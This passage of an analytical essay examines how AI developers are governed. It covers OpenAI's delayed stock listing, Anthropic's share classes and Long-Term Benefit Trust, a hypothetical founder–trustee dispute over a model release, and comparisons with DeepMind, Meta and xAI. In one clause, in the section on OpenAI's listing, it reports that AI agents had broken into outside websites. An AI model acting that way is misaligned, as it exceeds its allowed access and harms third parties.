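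Musk was also a poor representative of the public. He owned a rival AI company, xAI, and Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control of OpenAI for himself. Emails that became public during the litigation give some support to their account. In 2017, OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and the founders were negotiating over a for-profit arm. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that he feared the proposed terms would let Musk gain absolute control of AGI. He also told Altman that he did not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. The founders already suspected one another of wanting power, years before OpenAI was worth a fortune.

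### Plans for a stock-market listing

OpenAI loses money and needs a great deal of capital, so it faces the same pressure that pushed many nonprofits and mutuals to convert. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to go public, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment". AI agents had recently broken into outside websites, and he said the company had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability.

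Altman credited the nonprofit structure with making such choices possible. He said OpenAI had put up with the structure's complexity because it had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". This is the strongest argument for the Foundation, and an ordinary company would have found it harder to tell its investors the same.

The delay is weak evidence of restraint, however, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Ma notes that the company was already leaning toward 2027 in June, when markets were unsettled and shares in Musk's newly listed SpaceX had fallen sharply from their peak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that weak investor demand then led OpenAI to lower its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion. It was seeking a valuation of $1.25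 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion in September. Much better evidence would be OpenAI halting a release while investors were eager, even though this cost it a lot of money.

Brockman said in November that OpenAI expects to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Altman has promised that the nonprofit will still govern the company and that the mission will come first even if the shares fall a lot. A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell its shares and depend less on their price. But until it sells, its directors will be able to see within minutes how many billions its shares have lost in value because of a decision to halt a release.

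## Anthropic: trustees without shares and founders with them

Before Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he was one of the first trustees at Anthropic, the AI company founded by seven former OpenAI employees. Anthropic's trustees have even less money at stake than the Foundation's directors, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share with no claim on the profits. They could halve the company's value without losing any of their own money or shrinking an endowment in their care.

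Unlike the trustees, the founders own billions of dollars in shares, and they hold most of the votes that the trust lacks. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic therefore share control of it with founders who have very large stakes.

### Five classes of shares

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The buyers got a claim on future profits but very little control. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

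| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own, called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
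| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Two of those seats belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. The founders could keep both on the board even if every outside shareholder voted to replace them. Anthropic can also sell any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

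A majority of the founders decides how to cast these votes, so any four of them can win a general vote. If one left and the other six tied, the Class F votes would split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the other shareholders could decide the outcome. A founder loses her place in Founder LLC if she quits, dies, sells too many shares or is fired for cause, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

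Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. Lichtenberg points out that a founder can give away 98% and still help direct the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general votes. Patagonia's family similarly kept control of the company after giving away its profits.

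Agency theory makes this look dangerous. At a stake of 0.2%, Bebchuk and his colleagues' formula predicts that the founders would choose a worse project unless the value lost were about 500 times the extra benefit to themselves. Yet Bosch, the nearest precedent, has done well for decades under controllers with a far smaller stake. The founders' pledge is generous and should reassure anyone who worries that they will put their own wealth ahead of safety, but it doesn't limit their power, because they can give away nearly all the money and keep all the votes.

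The founders keep some votes even when the shares belong to a charity. Dario Amodei has irrevocable authority to vote the shares held by two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### Choosing trustees and directors

The trust has five seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees now choose their own successors, as the directors of most Danish foundations do. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe these rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

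Four of the seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of the trustees holds equity in Anthropic, which describes them as independent of its managers and investors.

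Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving, so the founders' influence over the original selection matters less than it did, though each group of trustees has helped choose the next. Because terms last one year, the other trustees can quickly drop a colleague who neglects the job, but also one who keeps asking awkward questions.

The trust's main power is to appoint and remove four directors, a majority of the board on paper, but its appointees have not always held a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that one of the trust's appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie. For about five months, then,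 the founders and the investors' director could have outvoted the trust's directors without any rule change, because the trustees had not filled the empty seat.

The trust is supposed to make the board more independent of management, but its power to elect most of the directors also exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule with the same aim. Because one holder elects most of its board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, though the committee cannot override the trust's choice of directors.

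### How the trust can change or end

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees. The lawyers called this last route a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees, and the required majority was supposed to grow over time.

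Later reports put that majority at 85%, but the figure is no longer reliable because Anthropic has since created the special shares for founders and employees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the October filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, someone who wants to overrule the trustees now has to persuade the company's own staff, which may be much easier than persuading 85% of its investors.

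For three years the public could not check any of this. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 barred anyone from converting the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, so any way of overriding the trustees had to be in the secret trust agreement. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements four days later. Its shares began trading on November 19, so investors had less than four weeks to study the rules of the trust, which chooses most of the board.

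When the Class F share disappears, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies have often used staggered terms to resist takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one year. Without the Class F share, the trust will have much less competition for control. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while they hold the share, and the trust to run it after enough of them have left.

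### If the trustees and founders disagree about a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model. All seven founders want to release it next Monday, and all four trustees think it is too dangerous.

The trustees need enough information to object. They can ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as when it wants to protect customers' secrets or when the burden of answering would far outweigh the benefit. The charter also requires Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Making a model available to customers over the internet may not count as a transfer, since the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Most of what the trustees know about the model will have come from people who want to release it.

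The trustees can then advise Anthropic to wait, but they can't order it to. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

The trustees' next step is to approach the directors they appointed. Under Delaware law the board is in charge of the company's business, so four directors who agree could instruct the managers to hold the model back and dismiss a chief executive who refused. But somebody has to put the matter to the board before Monday. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. If the founders treat the release as ordinary business, the directors may hear about it too late to stop it.

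The four directors may also disagree with the trustees. They don't work for the trust, and as directors of a public benefit corporation they have to weigh shareholders' interests too. A director could conclude in good faith that withholding the model would achieve little because a competitor is about to release one just as dangerous. OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

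The trustees could then remove the directors and appoint others. This is their strongest legal power, but probably their least useful in an emergency. They would have to find up to four people willing to join a divided board, and those people would have to learn enough about the model to vote on it. If this took three weeks, customers would have been using the model for most of that time.

If the trustees manage it anyway and the new board blocks the release, the founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's four directors, because the Class F share carries no vote on their seats. The board could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. He might then lose his place in Founder LLC, but the other six founders would keep the Class F share and could still fill the board's other three seats.

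On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. The founders might well get that support, as Sam Altman did from OpenAI's employees in 2023. Anthropic's employees work closely with the founders, and many own shares that would lose value if the company withheld its best model. They could back the founders with their votes and would not need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did.

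Employees could also use those votes to protect the trust. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and a founder who wanted to release a dangerous model would have to convince them. According to Rijo, employees lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, so those who disagree have more formal power if they stay than if they leave. Their votes give Anthropic a check that OpenAI lacked in 2023. But this check depends on employees opposing people they generally admire, somewhat against their own interests.

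The result would be very different if the founders wanted to withhold the model and outside investors wanted to release it. Investors could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. So the structure protects caution very well when the founders are cautious, but much less well when they and most of the staff want to go ahead.

### The designers' case and the doubts

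Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it wanted more than the legal form of a public benefit corporation, because that form doesn't make directors answer to the public or give them a reason to care about its welfare. The trust lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors.

Morley and colleagues defend the trust's close ties to the company as deliberate. Anthropic's founders thought that safety and commercial success depend on each other, since a company that falls behind will have little influence over how others develop AI. Trustees who knew nothing about the business could do a lot of damage. Danish companies did poorly when their boards were too separate from their foundations' boards, which gives this some support. The lawyers also called the trust a modest experiment, which is fair, since nobody had tried this arrangement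 before.

Frazier called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", meaning the trustees. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both effects are plausible, because a founder who wants the trust to outlast her will look for people who share her view of the mission, and they will often agree with her about whether a model is safe.

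Christiano left the trust in 2024, and none of the current trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may suit trustees whose main job is to appoint directors. But it is a more serious weakness in a dispute about a particular model, because a former central banker will find it hard to contradict Anthropic's researchers on how dangerous the model is.

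The law also gives the trustees more reason to fear acting than failing to act. The trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue, so it depends on others to enforce its terms. Morley and colleagues name the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They don't mention an attorney general or any other public official. A trustee who blocks a profitable release could therefore be sued by people who lost money, while one who allows the release of a dangerous model has less to fear from the public. Shareholders could in principle sue a trustee for neglecting safety, but they would more often have a financial reason to object to caution.

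In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after Altman's dismissal, Tallarita doubted that inventive legal structures could restrain the profit motive. A company can keep investors from voting out its directors, but it still needs money from investors and work from employees who expect their shares to rise.

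The stock-market listing may add to this pressure. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to strain the company's unusual governance. If a delay on safety grounds lowered Anthropic's share price by 2% from $83, each founder would lose about $400 million on paper, or about $80 million on the fifth of their shares they don't plan to give away, while a trustee would lose nothing. The trustees are therefore better placed to think clearly about such a delay, though the founders have more say in the decision.

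### What the trust has done so far

Anthropic has held back products that could have made money. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and it chose not to build models that generate images and video. Ya Libnan reports both decisions, drawing partly on the company's own filing. Anthropic cited safety as one reason for the second decision, but it also wanted to save computing power for other work, so that decision is weaker evidence of restraint.

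We can't learn much about the trust from either decision. The founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, so they might have limited Mythos Preview without any trustees. The trustees may have advised them to do it, but if managers were already inclined to, it is hard to tell whether the advice mattered. Good evidence of the trust's influence would be a case in which Anthropic planned to release a model, the trustees objected and the company then changed its decision. No such case has come to light.

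The trust's appointments are easier to observe. In April 2026 it put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, on Anthropic's board. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust also appears to have appointed, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. If a dispute over a model reaches the board, directors the trust chose will probably look at it first. Narasimhan also has experience in the drug industry of waiting for permission to sell a product. The trust's influence through these appointments is real but indirect, and outsiders can't yet tell whether it has changed a decision.

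Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust. An annual commentary could become a useful check because it would give the trustees a regular opportunity to disagree with the company in public. Readers could also learn something about a trustee who didn't use that opportunity in a bad year.

### Developers whose owners are in charge

Anthropic's founders set up the trust while they still controlled the company, whereas the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, sought independence after selling to Google in 2014. They spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google had no obvious reason to give up control of a company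 it had bought and was still funding. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

At Meta, which also develops AI, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes and owns about 13% of the company. Agency theory would expect that stake to make him careful with the company's money. But Ya Libnan reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue. Zuckerberg's share of the full amount would be about $2.3 billion. The prospect of such a loss did not make him listen to those shareholders, perhaps because his stake also gave him a share of the profits from the products that led to the settlement, and he expected to gain more by keeping them.

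Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, xAI. Fan and Nguyen explain that concerns about AI safety motivated both xAI's original structure and Anthropic's. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status the next year, and Musk didn't need any trustees' consent to do this. At Anthropic, four founders who wanted to do the same would at least face directors they had not chosen.

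These comparisons can't show that the trust causes anyone to behave better, though they make it look useful. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and their founders chose how to govern them. People who worry a lot about safety are more likely to create a trust and also more likely to hold back a dangerous model, so Anthropic would look more cautious than its rivals even if its trustees never did anything. The companies also differ in how much money they need and what they sell, and outsiders rarely hear about releases a company considered and rejected.

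Researchers may eventually get a better comparison by looking at how Anthropic handles risky releases before and after the Class F share disappears. The trust will still choose most of the board then, but the founders will no longer have a guaranteed majority of the general votes. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because the share disappears only after most of the founders have left, and their departure alone could make the company more or less cautious.
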